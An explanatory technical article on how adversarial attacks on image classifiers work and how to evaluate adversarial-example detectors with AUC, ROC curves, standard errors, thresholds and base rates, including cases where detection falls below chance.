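# Evaluating adversarial-example detectors with AUC across attack types and strengths, and why results can fall below chance

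## What adversarial-example detectors do and what they are tested against

An adversarial example is an input, most often an image, that someone has altered slightly to make a machine-learning classifier give a wrong answer. An adversarial-example detector gives each input a number, the anomaly score, and flags the input as adversarial if the score passes a set threshold. Researchers usually report a detector's quality as AUC, the probability that a random adversarial example scores higher than a random clean (unattacked) image. AUC can vary greatly with the attack, so interpreting it requires some knowledge of what the attacks do to an image and what the detectors measure.

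### One image, from input to flag

An image classifier takes pixel values and computes one raw number, called a logit, for each class. The softmax function turns the logits into values between 0 and 1 that add up to 1. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, treat these values as probabilities, and the classifier predicts the class with the largest one.

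The best-known example is a photograph of a panda that Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) used in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* to attack GoogLeNet, an image classifier. GoogLeNet labelled the original "panda" with 57.7% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Goodfellow and colleagues then shifted each pixel value by 0.007, about one step on the brightness scale of an ordinary 8-bit image. The photograph looks the same to a person, but GoogLeNet labelled the altered version "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence.

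A detector scores each image and flags those that score above a threshold set by its operator. In an invented example with a threshold of 0.6, the detector passes the original photograph, which scores 0.2, and flags the altered one, which scores 0.9. It must score each image on its own, without the original for comparison.

If the classifier still answered "panda" after the alteration, the altered photograph would not count as an adversarial example. *MEAD* (Granese, Picot and colleagues, 2022), a framework for evaluating detectors, discards such failed attacks before computing any scores.

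### How much change an attack may make

Without some limit an attacker could simply replace the panda with a photograph of a gibbon. The perturbation budget, written epsilon (ε), is the largest change allowed, and it means nothing until one says how to measure the change. Three measures, or norms, recur in the literature. Take an image of four pixel values on a scale from 0 to 1, and an attack that changes them by +0.1, −0.2, 0 and +0.2:

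- The L1 norm adds up the sizes of the changes: 0.1 + 0.2 + 0 + 0.2 = 0.5.
- The L2 norm is the ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the summed squares: √(0.01 + 0.04 + 0 + 0.04) = 0.3.
- The L-infinity norm is the largest single change: 0.2.

(Some attacks use a further measure, L0, which counts the altered pixels; here it is 3.)

Budgets in different norms cannot be compared directly. A colour image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures, has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 values. Shifting every value by 8/255, or about 0.031, produces an L-infinity change of 0.031, an L2 change of 1.74 and an L1 change of about 96. Switching five values from fully off to fully on produces an L-infinity change of 1, an L2 change of 2.24 and an L1 change of 5. The pixel scale also matters, since a budget of 8 on a scale of 0 to 255 is the same as 0.031 on a scale of 0 to 1.

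A larger budget fools the classifier more often but makes the change easier for a person to notice, according to the *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (2016). Granese and colleagues use L-infinity budgets from 0.0315 to 0.5. At 0.5, every pixel value can change by up to half its range, which people would notice. Carlini and Wagner warn that no norm perfectly measures what people see as similar.

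Goodfellow and colleagues offer an explanation for why such small changes work, using a linear model that multiplies each of n pixel values by a weight and adds up the results. If the weights have average size m, and the attacker moves each value by ε, up where the weight is positive and down where it is negative, the sum grows by εmn. With ε = 0.01, m = 0.1 and n = 3,072, the sum grows by about 3, although each value moves by only 0.01. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out in the sum, so a noisy image and an adversarial one can differ from the original by equal amounts but have quite different effects on the model.

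### The attacks

Most attacks on image classifiers use the gradient, which gives the direction in which to move each pixel value to increase the classifier's error. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), the attack in the panda example, takes a single step:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇J(x, y))

Here x is the clean image, y is its correct label, and J is the classifier's loss, which measures its error. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019) describes the next step, clipping the result to valid pixel values.

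The basic iterative method (BIM) takes many smaller steps instead and keeps the total change within ε. Feinman, Curtin and colleagues (2017), in *Detecting Adversarial Samples from Artifacts*, point out that the attacker can stop at the first wrong answer or keep pushing the image deeper into the wrong class. Ma, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Characterizing Adversarial Subspaces Using Local Intrinsic Dimensionality*, label these variants BIM-a and BIM-b. Projected gradient descent (PGD) is nearly the same procedure but starts from a random point within ε of the original image. It has become the standard benchmark attack, according to *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025).

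DeepFool and the Carlini-Wagner attack look for the smallest change that makes the classifier mislabel an image, rather than working within a fixed limit on the change's size. DeepFool (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard, 2015) treats the boundaries between classes as flat near the image, moves the image to the nearest one, and repeats until the label changes. A final overshoot of 2% carries the image across the boundary. The Carlini-Wagner attack minimises the size of the change plus a penalty, which keeps falling until the wrong class's logit leads all the others by a margin κ (kappa), the required confidence. At κ = 0, the image can settle just past the boundary. *Detecting Adversarial Images through Response Profiles of Vision-Language Models* (Vashagh and Razavi-Far, 2026) sets κ to 10, which pushes the image well past the boundary.

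Other attacks don't need access to the classifier's internals. Square Attack queries the classifier with random changes to the image, looking for those that increase the error. HopSkipJump also uses queries, but it estimates the gradient's direction from the outputs. Spatial transformation slightly shifts or rotates the image without changing its colours. A norm budget does not suit this attack, so Granese and colleagues limit the rotation and shift instead. The related "flow" attack in Vashagh and Razavi-Far bends the image smoothly. AutoAttack, which Croce and Hein introduced in 2020, combines several different attacks that need no hand-tuned parameters.

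The same attack procedure can use different objectives, so an attack's name does not fully specify it. PGD normally increases the cross-entropy loss, which pushes the image into a wrong class. Granese and colleagues also run it with three other objectives, including Gini impurity, which is one minus the square root of the summed squared class probabilities. With two classes, this is 0.01 when the probabilities are 0.99 and 0.01, and 0.29 when they are equal. Maximising it therefore moves images towards the decision boundary, where the classifier is least certain, and away from the regions that cross-entropy attacks reach.

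### What the detectors measure

Many detectors share Feinman and colleagues' explicit assumption that real images occupy a thin region, or manifold, in the space of all possible pixel combinations, and that a change meaningless to a person must push an image off it. The detectors look for different signs that an image has left the manifold.

**Kernel density** measures how close the image lies to familiar training data. Feinman and colleagues compare the activations of the classifier's last hidden layer with those of the training images in the predicted class, which for the altered panda are the gibbons. Each training image at distance d adds exp(−d²/σ²) to the total. This value is close to 1 for a near image and close to 0 for a distant one, and the bandwidth σ sets what counts as near. A low total means the image is unfamiliar, so it gets a high anomaly score.

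**Dropout uncertainty**, the second measure in the same paper, is meant for images that are too close to the wrong class's training data for the density measure to detect. Feinman and colleagues run the classifier 50 times, each time with a random selection of its units switched off, and compute how much the outputs vary. The score is low if all 50 runs confidently output "gibbon" and high if the outputs switch between "gibbon" and "panda".

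**Local intrinsic dimensionality** (LID) is about how quickly neighbours accumulate with distance. On a flat sheet, doubling the radius of a circle takes in four times as many evenly spread points, and ln 4 / ln 2 = 2, the sheet's dimension. Ma and colleagues estimate the same quantity around an image from the distances r₁ to r_k to its k nearest neighbours:

LID = −1 / (average of ln(rᵢ / r_k))

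One detector computes local intrinsic dimensionality (LID) at several layers of the classifier. LID is expected to be higher for adversarial examples, because their neighbours come from more than one region of the data. In one illustration, two points have the same kernel density and the same number of nearby neighbours, but their LID values are about 1.5 and 4.4.

Three further methods use the image itself or a processed copy of it. **Feature squeezing** simplifies the image, for instance by reducing its colour depth or smoothing it, and compares the classifier's predictions before and after. **MagNet** passes the image through a network trained to reproduce clean images, and treats the image as suspicious if the reconstruction error or the shift in class probabilities is large. Detectors based on **natural scene statistics** rely on regularities in the pixel values of ordinary photographs,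 which adversarial changes disturb.

The easiest score to compute is **classifier confidence**, the largest softmax probability. A detector using this score treats low values as suspicious, on the assumption that a classifier is less certain when fooled. But an attack can also make the classifier more confident. In the panda example, the anomaly score (one minus the confidence) is 0.423 for the clean photograph and 0.007 for the altered one, so the altered image looks more normal. Vashagh and Razavi-Far give the same reason for not relying on confidence alone.

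Recent detectors use **vision-language models** such as CLIP, which places images and text in a shared space where one can measure how well a caption fits an image. In *A Classifier-Agnostic Zero-Shot Adversarial Attack Detection via CLIP*, Krakover, Levi and colleagues (2026) compare each image with ten captions such as "An image with corrupted pixels". They use 200 clean images to find the direction along which the ten similarities vary most, and score each image by its position along that direction. The calculation does not determine which end of the direction indicates an attack, so the designers have to choose.

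Vashagh and Razavi-Far compare an image with 70 general captions on subjects such as animals, vehicles and food. They condense the similarities into 43 measurements, some of which record how the model's response changes when the image is slightly shifted or blurred. A small neural network turns these measurements into a score. In their experiments, the CLIP-style model is itself the classifier under attack, whereas Krakover and colleagues use CLIP to protect a separate classifier that the detector never inspects.

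### Supervised and unsupervised detectors

A supervised detector learns from both clean images and examples of an attack, while an unsupervised one learns from clean images only. Granese and colleagues classify natural scene statistics, LID and the combination of kernel density with dropout uncertainty as supervised, and feature squeezing and MagNet as unsupervised. Krakover and colleagues' detector is unsupervised, and Vashagh and Razavi-Far's is supervised.

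The term "supervised" describes the whole detector, not the quantity it measures. Kernel density needs only clean training data, but Feinman and colleagues' detector is supervised because they fit a logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, to combine density with uncertainty. A supervised detector learns from the attack it is trained on whether high or low density is suspicious. Someone who uses raw density as the score has to decide that beforehand, and can be wrong.

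Training sets for supervised detectors often contain noisy images as well as clean and adversarial ones. For each adversarial example, Ma and colleagues add random noise of the same size to the original clean image and label the result as harmless. Without these noisy images, the detector might learn to flag any altered image.

### Attacks that ignore the detector and attacks that do not

Every attack described so far is detector-unaware: it targets the classifier and takes no account of any detector. A detector-aware attack pursues both goals. In a common form, the attacker looks for an image x′ within the budget that maximises

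J(x′, y) − λ · s(x′)

where s is the anomaly score and λ (lambda) sets how much a low score is worth to the attacker. At λ = 0 the attack is detector-unaware again. The weight λ is one example of a stealth setting, a control that makes the attack harder to notice; a tighter perturbation budget is another.

Whether an attacker knows about the detector is separate from whether the attack is white-box or black-box, which usually concerns the classifier. A white-box attacker knows the classifier's weights and gradients, while a black-box attacker can only send it queries, and either may be unaware of the detector. Granese and colleagues use both kinds of attack and assume throughout that the attacker does not know the detection method. In Vashagh and Razavi-Far's standard tests, the attacker has full access to the vision-language model from which the detector takes its measurements, but optimises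 only against the classification. A separate comparison in the same paper includes detector-aware optimisation, which requires new adversarial examples for each detector because an image optimised to lower one detector's score may not lower another's.

### Counting the flags

Two rates describe how a detector performs at a given threshold. The true-positive rate (TPR) is the share of adversarial examples that it flags, and the false-positive rate (FPR) is the share of clean images that it flags. For example, if a detector with a threshold of 0.6 flags 170 of 200 adversarial examples and 50 of 1,000 clean images, its TPR is 85% and its FPR is 5%. Raising the threshold to 0.8 can't increase either rate, and the detector will probably raise fewer false alarms but miss more attacks.

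A detector that flags every input has a TPR of 100%, so a high TPR alone doesn't show that a detector works well. Papers therefore fix one rate and report the other. Granese and colleagues report the FPR at the threshold where the TPR is 95%. In one experiment, Vashagh and Razavi-Far report the TPR at the threshold where the FPR is 5%. Each of these rates describes the detector at a single threshold, while AUC covers all thresholds.

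## Computing AUC for one attack and reading it correctly

Computing an AUC requires one detector's scores for clean images and for the successful adversarial examples from a single attack at a single strength. Suppose a detector gives four clean images the scores 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.7, and four adversarial examples the scores 0.3, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.9. No threshold separates the two groups, because one clean image scores above three of the adversarial examples.

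### From scores to a curve

The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots TPR against FPR as the threshold changes. With the threshold above 0.9, the detector flags nothing, so both rates are zero. Each time the threshold drops below an image's score, the curve moves up by 0.25 if the image is adversarial or right by 0.25 if it is clean.

| Threshold just below | Newly flagged image | FPR | TPR |
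|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | adversarial | 0% | 25% |
| 0.7 | clean | 25% | 25% |
| 0.6 | adversarial | 25% | 50% |
| 0.5 | adversarial | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | clean | 50% | 75% |
| 0.3 | adversarial | 50% | 100% |
| 0.2 | clean | 75% | 100% |
| 0.1 | clean | 100% | 100% |

AUC is the area under this curve. Each clean image adds a strip one quarter wide, whose height is the share of adversarial examples that score above that image. The heights are 25%, 75%, 100% and 100%, which average 75%, so the AUC is 0.75.

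Counting pairs gives the same answer. There are 16 ways to pair an adversarial example with a clean image. The adversarial example at 0.3 scores higher than two clean images, those at 0.5 and 0.6 each score higher than three, and the one at 0.9 scores higher than all four. So 12 of the 16 pairs are ranked correctly, which gives an AUC of 0.75.

With 1,000 images of each kind there are a million pairs, but sorting the scores avoids having to compare each pair. If all the scores are ranked from lowest to highest, the count is the sum of the ranks of the m adversarial examples minus m(m + 1)/2. Here the ranks are 3, 5, 6 and 8, so the count is 22 − 10 = 12. This count is called the Mann-Whitney U statistic.

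A tie between a clean image and an adversarial example counts as half. If the clean image at 0.7 had scored 0.6 instead, it would tie with one adversarial example, and the total would be 12.5 out of 16. On the curve, the threshold passes both images at once, so the line runs diagonally. Gneiting and Vogel (2018) justify the straight line in *Receiver Operating Characteristic (ROC) Curves* on the grounds that its points are the rates an operator would get by choosing at random between the thresholds at its two ends.

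The rule for ties matters most when a detector gives many images the same score. If every image gets the same score, the AUC is 0.5, but a program that gives ties no credit will report 0. An AUC of exactly 0.500 can be a sign of ties. *Noise Sensitivity-Based Energy Efficient and Robust Adversary Detection in Neural Networks* (Sterneck, Moitra and Panda, 2021) reports that value in five of the 25 combinations of training and test attack in one experiment. With 10,000 clean and 10,000 adversarial inputs, random scores would give an AUC that rounds to 0.500 only about one time in ten, so those detectors probably gave nearly every input the same score.

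Reversing the sign of every score turns each correctly ranked pair into a wrongly ranked one. In the example, 4 of the 16 pairs are then correct and the AUC is 0.25. An evaluator can cause this by mistake, for instance by using a classifier's confidence as the anomaly score when low confidence should raise suspicion. An attack can also cause it. A score with an AUC of 0 separates the two groups perfectly, but in the wrong direction, while a constant score has an AUC of 0.5 and carries no information. Gneiting and Vogel propose the label "abysmal" for every AUC of 0.50 or less, and Sterneck and colleagues call a detector with an AUC of 0 "entirely inaccurate". Both descriptions apply to the score as the detector uses it.

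AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all eight scores by 1,000, or taking their logarithms, leaves it at 0.75. It can therefore be used to compare detectors whose scores are on different scales, such as a density and a probability, but it cannot be used to choose a threshold.

### When both sets of scores follow a bell curve

If the clean scores and the adversarial scores each follow a normal distribution, the AUC depends only on their means and variances:

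AUC = Φ((mean_adv − mean_clean) / √(var_adv + var_clean))

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z. A supplement to *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (2023) gives the short proof. If an adversarial score and a clean score are drawn independently, the adversarial score minus the clean score is also normal. Its mean is the adversarial mean minus the clean mean, and its variance is the sum of the two variances. The AUC is the probability that this difference is above zero.

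Suppose both distributions have a standard deviation of 1. If the adversarial mean is 1 higher than the clean mean, the AUC is Φ(1/√2), or 0.76. If it is 2 higher, the AUC is 0.92, and if it is 1 lower, the AUC is 0.24. If the adversarial mean is 1 higher but the adversarial standard deviation is 3, the AUC falls from 0.76 to 0.62.

*ROC Analyses Based on Measuring Evidence* (2021) proves that when clean and adversarial scores are both normally distributed, the AUC is above one half exactly when the adversarial mean is higher, whatever the spreads. This does not hold for scores in general. If the clean scores are 1, 2, 3 and 4 and the adversarial scores are 0, 0, 0 and 100, the adversarial mean is ten times the clean mean, but the adversarial score is higher in only 4 of the 16 pairs, so the AUC is 0.25. Anomaly scores such as reconstruction errors and distances often have long upper tails,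 so comparing mean scores is a poor way to check whether a detector ranks adversarial examples above clean ones.

### How far chance can move an AUC from one half

A detector whose score is pure noise will rarely get an AUC of exactly 0.5 on a finite test. With n clean images and m adversarial examples, its AUC varies around one half with a standard error of

√((n + m + 1) / (12nm))

*Using permutations to assess confounding in machine learning applications for digital health* (2018) gives the formula and notes that the AUC is roughly normal on large test sets. The formula assumes no ties and that all the images are independent.

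With 1,000 images of each kind, the standard error is 0.013, so an uninformative score will give an AUC between about 0.475 and 0.525 in 95% of tests. With 50 of each, the standard error is 0.058 and the 95% range is about 0.39 to 0.61.

Suppose a paper reports an AUC of 0.47. With 1,000 attacks and 1,000 clean images, that is 2.3 standard errors below one half, and chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in about 2% of tests. This is fair evidence that the detector tends to rank attacks as more normal than clean images, though the tendency is tiny (53% of pairs are in the wrong order). With 50 of each, 0.47 is half a standard error below one half. Chance would produce a gap at least that large in about 60% of tests, so we can't infer the direction of the ranking from this result. Even with 1,000 of each, the evidence is weaker if 0.47 is the lowest value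 in a table of 50 cells, because a result with a 2% chance should turn up about once in 50 tests.

The smaller group limits the precision of the AUC estimate. With 50 adversarial examples and 10,000 clean images, the standard error is 0.041, only slightly smaller than with 50 of each. Weak attacks often leave few adversarial examples because the evaluator discards the failed attempts. An attack that fools the classifier on 5% of 1,000 images leaves only 50.

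The formula also assumes that clean and adversarial scores have the same distribution, which is a stronger condition than an AUC of one half. Grendár (2025), in *Wilcoxon-Mann-Whitney Test of No Group Discrimination*, simulated two normal distributions with the same mean but standard deviations of 0.1 and 3, so the true AUC was one half. Over 10,000 simulated tests with 1,000 scores of each kind, the standard deviation of the AUC was 0.0155, compared with the formula's 0.013. It was larger because the narrow group lies almost entirely near the shared mean, so the AUC is close to the share of the wide group above that mean, which varies like the proportion of heads in 1,000 coin tosses. Under these conditions, an AUC of 0.47 is 1.9 standard errors below one half, and about 5% of tests would give a result at least as far from one half by chance.

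Grendár's example also shows that a score can be useful even when its AUC is one half. If the clean scores were the narrow group, a detector that flagged any score more than 0.3 from zero, in either direction, would catch 92% of the attacks and raise false alarms on 0.3% of the clean images. A detector that flagged only high scores would miss about half of the attacks.

When the AUC is not one half, its standard error has to be estimated from the scores. Grendár's method computes, for each adversarial example, the share of clean images that score below it, and for each clean image, the share of adversarial examples that score above it. The variance of the first set of shares divided by m, plus the variance of the second set divided by n, estimates the squared standard error of the AUC. In the eight-image example, the adversarial shares are 0.5, 0.75, 0.75 and 1, and the clean shares are 1,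 1, 0.75 and 0.25, which gives a standard error of about 0.20. The approximation is rough for so few images, but it shows that an AUC of 0.75 from four images of each kind is compatible with a detector that performs no better than chance.

Researchers often train a detector several times from different random starting points, called seeds, and the "±" in a published table may be the standard deviation over those runs. This measures how much the AUC changes with retraining, but not how much it would change with a different set of test images, particularly if all the runs use the same ones.

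### Several adversarial examples from one photograph

A test set usually includes the clean originals of its adversarial examples. An unusually noisy photograph may get a high anomaly score both before and after an attack. If the evaluator pools several attacks, that photograph appears many times, and its noise affects the score of every copy.

The bootstrap is a common way to compute a confidence interval for an AUC. It draws a new test set at random from the original, allowing repeats, computes the AUC, and does this perhaps a thousand times. The middle 95% of the results form the interval. The ordinary version draws each score separately, which treats five altered copies of one photograph as carrying as much information as five different photographs.

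Pang, Ju and colleagues (2023), in *Nonparametric bootstrap methods for interval estimation*, measured the effect in simulations of a blood test for a pig virus. Each simulation had 100 animals with six readings each. Sixty of the animals gave one negative reading and five positive ones, much like a clean photograph with five adversarial versions, and the other 40 gave only negative readings. A 95% interval should contain the true AUC in 95% of simulations. When readings from the same animal resembled one another, the ordinary bootstrap's intervals contained it in only 63% to 82%, depending on the setting. Resampling whole animals, with all their readings, raised this to about 94%. When readings from the same animal were almost independent, both methods worked.

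For detectors, the equivalent is to resample by source image:

1. List the original photographs.
2. Draw the same number of photographs from the list at random, allowing repeats.
3. For each one drawn, include its clean version and all of its successful adversarial versions.
4. Compute the AUC, and repeat.

Ignoring the sources can make the interval too wide as well as too narrow. With one attack, each photograph has one clean version and at most one adversarial version. If both versions score high, drawing the photograph an extra time adds a high clean score, which lowers the AUC, and a high adversarial score, which raises it. These effects partly cancel, but an ordinary bootstrap doesn't account for that. Pang and colleagues' results fit this explanation. In a second simulation, all six readings from an animal had the same status, so nothing cancelled. The ordinary intervals did even worse,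 containing the true value in only 55% to 75% of the simulations with correlated readings. Resampling by source image handles both cases, so the evaluator doesn't have to work out which one applies.

### Rates at a fixed threshold

AUC gives equal weight to every false-positive rate from 0 to 100%. Few operators would run a detector that flags half of all ordinary images, so papers also report rates measured at more realistic thresholds.

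The highest-scoring 1% of clean images determine the threshold for TPR at 1% FPR. That is ten images if the test set has 1,000 clean images, but only one if it has 100. An uninformative score gets a TPR of 1% at 1% FPR and 5% at 5% FPR, so a TPR that looks very low may still be better than chance.

For the FPR at 95% TPR, the adversarial examples determine the threshold instead. Lower is better, and an uninformative score gives a rate of 95%. The FPR at 95% TPR depends on the lowest-scoring adversarial examples, while the TPR at 1% FPR depends on the highest-scoring clean images, so a detector can do well on one and badly on the other.

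The rows below show how much these rates can differ at the same AUC when clean and adversarial scores are both normally distributed. The clean scores have a standard deviation of 1 in every row. The spread of the adversarial scores varies, and the gap between the means is set to keep the AUC at 0.92.

| Adversarial standard deviation | AUC | TPR at 1% FPR | TPR at 5% FPR | FPR at 95% TPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
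| 3 | 0.92 | 76% | 83% | 68% |
| 1 | 0.92 | 37% | 64% | 36% |
| 1/3 | 0.92 | 0.6% | 32% | 17% |

In the last row, the detector ranks 92% of pairs correctly but catches fewer attacks at 1% FPR than random flagging would. The adversarial scores form a narrow cluster well above the average clean score, but the highest 1% of clean scores are higher still. In the first row, the adversarial scores are widely spread. Many are far above all the clean scores, but some are among the lowest clean scores, so catching 95% of attacks means flagging two thirds of the clean images.

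### An AUC above one half with detection below chance

A real evaluation produced a result similar to the table's last row. In *Learning to Verify*, a separate paper from their work on vision-language models, Vashagh and Razavi-Far (2026) trained a second network to check a classifier's answers. The anomaly score is one minus the probability that the second network gives to the class the classifier chose. One test used SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, and a Carlini-Wagner-style attack in the L2 norm that also took the detector into account.

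The AUC was 71.5%, which falls in the range that Gneiting and Vogel would label "moderate". At 5% FPR, the TPR was 2.4%. Flagging 5% of all images at random would catch about twice as many attacks.

Each run used 1,000 adversarial examples and 2,000 clean images. At 5% FPR, the detector flagged 100 clean images and about 24 adversarial ones, whereas random guessing would flag about 50 adversarial ones. Sampling error does not explain this shortfall, because the gap is 2.6 percentage points, the standard error at that FPR is a little under one point, and the result hardly changed over three runs.

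At 1% FPR the TPR was 1.6%, so the ROC curve starts slightly above the diagonal that represents chance. The detector flagged 16 adversarial examples, where chance would give 10. Between 1% and 5% FPR the curve is nearly flat and drops below the diagonal, because the detector flags another 4% of the clean images but only another 0.8% of the adversarial ones.

After such a start, the curve has to climb steeply to reach a total area of 0.715. The first 5% of the horizontal axis contributes only about 0.001, so the TPR must average about 75% over the other 95%, compared with 52.5% for the diagonal. The climb would have to begin by an FPR of about 29% even if all the remaining adversarial examples had the same score and the curve jumped straight from 2.4% to 100%.

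So most of the adversarial examples must score higher than a typical clean image but lower than the highest-scoring 5% of clean images. Ranking attacks above typical clean images raises the AUC, but it doesn't help an operator who can flag only 5% of clean images, because the threshold lies above nearly all of the attacks.

The slope of the ROC curve at a given score is the likelihood ratio, which is how common that score is among adversarial examples divided by how common it is among clean images. Gneiting and Vogel prove that this ratio never falls as the score rises if and only if the curve is concave, meaning that it never gets steeper from left to right. The SVHN curve flattens between 1% and 5% FPR and then gets steeper. Scores in the flat stretch are about five times as common among clean images as among attacks, so an image with one of these very high scores is less suspicious than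 one with a somewhat lower score. Gneiting and Vogel point out that small departures from concavity are normal in any finite test, and the eight-image curve has several, but a dip below the diagonal that recurs over three runs is more serious.

Two normal distributions would not reproduce this curve. If their means and spreads are chosen to match the AUC and the TPR at 5% FPR, they predict a TPR below 0.1% at 1% FPR, but the measured value was 1.6%. A few of the attacked images evidently failed to evade the detector and scored among the highest of all images. The two-normal formula is a good guide to how spread affects a curve, but it is not a substitute for reporting the measured rates.

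The detector actually used a slightly different rule, with a separate threshold for each class the classifier might predict. With those thresholds, it flagged 5.1% of clean images and caught about 5.5% of the attacks, roughly what it would catch by flagging images at random. Against a detector-aware PGD attack on the same dataset, the AUC was 80.8% and the TPR at 5% FPR was 41.7%. The AUCs for the two attacks differ by 9 points, and the TPRs at 5% FPR differ by 39.

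A partial remedy is to compute the area only up to an acceptable false-positive rate (FPR), as *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) recommends. For the SVHN attack, the two measured rates imply an area between 0.0006 and 0.0011 up to 5% FPR. Random guessing would give 0.00125 over the same range, so this bounded AUC is below chance even though the full AUC is far above it.

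### A near-perfect ranking with the wrong threshold

Sterneck and colleagues' detector is a small network that reads the activations of one layer inside the classifier and outputs a probability that the input is adversarial. They trained it on FGSM examples and tested it on PGD examples, using an equal number of clean and adversarial inputs. Against the weakest PGD attack, the AUC was 0.999, but the accuracy was 50.4%, about what guessing would give.

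Both numbers are correct. Accuracy requires a threshold, and the default for a probability is 0.5. Nearly every input, clean or adversarial, scored far below that, so the detector labeled almost all of them clean and was right about the clean half. But adversarial inputs almost always scored higher than clean ones. About 99% of the clean inputs scored between 0.000001 and 0.001, and over 99% of the adversarial ones scored above 0.001. Sterneck and colleagues calculate that a threshold of 0.001 would have detected the attacks with over 99% accuracy.

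With an accuracy of 50.4%, this detector would have looked worthless, but it only needed a new threshold. In deployment, the threshold of 0.5 would still have let the attacks through, regardless of the AUC. Sterneck and colleagues found the threshold of 0.001 by looking at the test scores, which an operator facing a new attack could not do. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* lists tuning thresholds on test data as a common cause of overly optimistic results.

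A fair alternative is to set the threshold using only clean images held out from the test, at the score that 1% of them exceed. For Sterneck and colleagues' detector, the threshold would have been close to 0.001. This wouldn't help on SVHN, because the problem there is the order of the scores, and no threshold gives a useful detection rate at a low false-positive rate.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

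TPR, FPR and AUC do not depend on how common attacks are, but the number of false alarms an operator has to handle does. TPR is computed only from adversarial images and FPR only from clean ones, so doubling the number of clean images in a test leaves TPR, FPR and AUC about the same.

*Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* describes a detector with a TPR of 99% and an FPR of 1%, used on data with 100 clean inputs for every attack. For every 99 attacks it catches, it raises 100 false alarms, so more than half of its alarms are wrong even though its ROC curve looks excellent.

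Attacks on a public image service could be much rarer than that. Suppose a million images arrive and 100 of them are adversarial, and the detector has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%. It catches 90 attacks and flags 9,999 of the 999,900 clean images. Fewer than one alarm in 100 is real. This share is called the precision:

precision = p · TPR / (p · TPR + (1 − p) · FPR)

where p is the share of incoming images that are adversarial. In a test set that is half adversarial, the same detector has a precision of 98.9%. In the stream, where p is 0.0001, its precision is 0.9%. A precision from a balanced test is therefore meaningless for deployment unless someone recalculates it with a realistic p.

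The detector from the SVHN test would do far worse in the same stream. With its threshold at 5% FPR, it would catch two or three of the 100 attacks and raise about 50,000 false alarms.

Computer security has long faced this problem. Stefan Axelsson argued in 2000 that a system for detecting network intrusions is of little use without a very low false-positive rate. Erbacher (2022) revisited this argument in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* and found that most machine-learning systems still had false-positive rates of around one in a hundred, and only rare exceptions reached one in a thousand.

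Neither rate would be low enough for the stream of a million images. If the detector still catches 90 of the 100 attacks and the operator wants at least half of the alarms to be real, the detector can raise at most 90 false alarms on the 999,900 clean images, an FPR of about 0.009%.

Most test sets are too small to confirm such a rate. If a detector raises no false alarms on 1,000 clean images, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.3%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Lowering that limit to 0.01% would require about 30,000 clean images with no false alarms, and the standard CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000.

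## Choosing the clean images, attacks and training data for the test

The false-positive rate and the AUC depend on which clean images the evaluator puts in the test set. The evaluator also decides whether failed attacks count, whether the clean group includes noisy images, and whether the detector may train on the attack it will face. Each of these decisions can change the AUC by several points, even with the same detector.

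### Clean images that the classifier gets wrong

A classifier with 90% accuracy mislabels one clean image in ten. These mislabelled images tend to get high anomaly scores, but flagging one is a false alarm because it hasn't been attacked. Miller, Wang and Kesidis (2017), in *When Not to Classify*, measured how much more often this happens than with correctly classified images. Their detector learns which activations are typical of each class at several layers of the classifier. The anomaly score rises when an image's activations are untypical of the assigned class and typical of another. It therefore rises for a photograph of a cat that an attacker has altered to be labelled "dog", and also for an unaltered one that the classifier mistakes for a dog.

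On CIFAR-10, the detector flagged 12.2% of all clean images and 19.3% of the misclassified ones at one threshold, and 8.5% and 15.9% at a stricter one. The classifier was right on 89.5% of the 10,000 test images, so about 1,050 were misclassified. These images account for roughly 200 of the 1,216 false alarms at the first threshold, so leaving them out would only lower the false-positive rate from 12.2% to about 11.3%.

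The effect on AUC can be larger. A simpler version of the detector, tested against FGSM, had an AUC of 0.876 with all the clean images and 0.916 with only the correctly classified ones. When the clean group has two parts, its AUC is the average of the AUCs for each part, weighted by size. The AUC for the misclassified images alone therefore follows from

0.876 = 0.895 × 0.916 + 0.105 × AUC(misclassified)

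which gives about 0.54. This version of the detector could barely distinguish a clean image that the classifier got wrong from an attack.

Miller and colleagues call a test that excludes misclassified images "ideal" and point out that an operator couldn't exclude them in practice without knowing the true labels. Ma and colleagues do exclude them. Their CIFAR-10 classifier was 84.6% accurate, so they dropped about 1,540 of the 10,000 test images. Excluding these images separates the effect of the attack from the classifier's ordinary errors, but the AUC on all clean images is a better guide to deployment. Once the detector has scored every image, computing both AUCs takes no extra work.

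A detector can also account for the classifier's ordinary errors. A refined version of Miller and colleagues' detector gives less weight to pairs of classes that the classifier often confuses, so a cat labelled "dog" raises the score less than a cat labelled "truck". It also averages over the possible true classes instead of guessing one. Its AUC was 0.924 on all clean images, which is higher than the simpler version's AUC without the misclassified images. A test without misclassified images would probably have shown a smaller gain.

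### Failed attacks

Evaluators should attack only images that the classifier gets right. If the classifier already labels a cat "dog", an attack that changes nothing would count as a success. Altering such an image can also correct the label by accident. Miller and colleagues note this risk for an attacker who intercepts someone else's image without knowing its true class.

Counts help readers check that an evaluator followed this rule. Miller and colleagues write that they attacked only correctly classified test images, about 8,950 on CIFAR-10, and made one attempt per image. But they report 9,920 successful Carlini-Wagner examples, which is more than the number of images they say they attacked, so the paper's counts don't give a reliable success rate for that attack.

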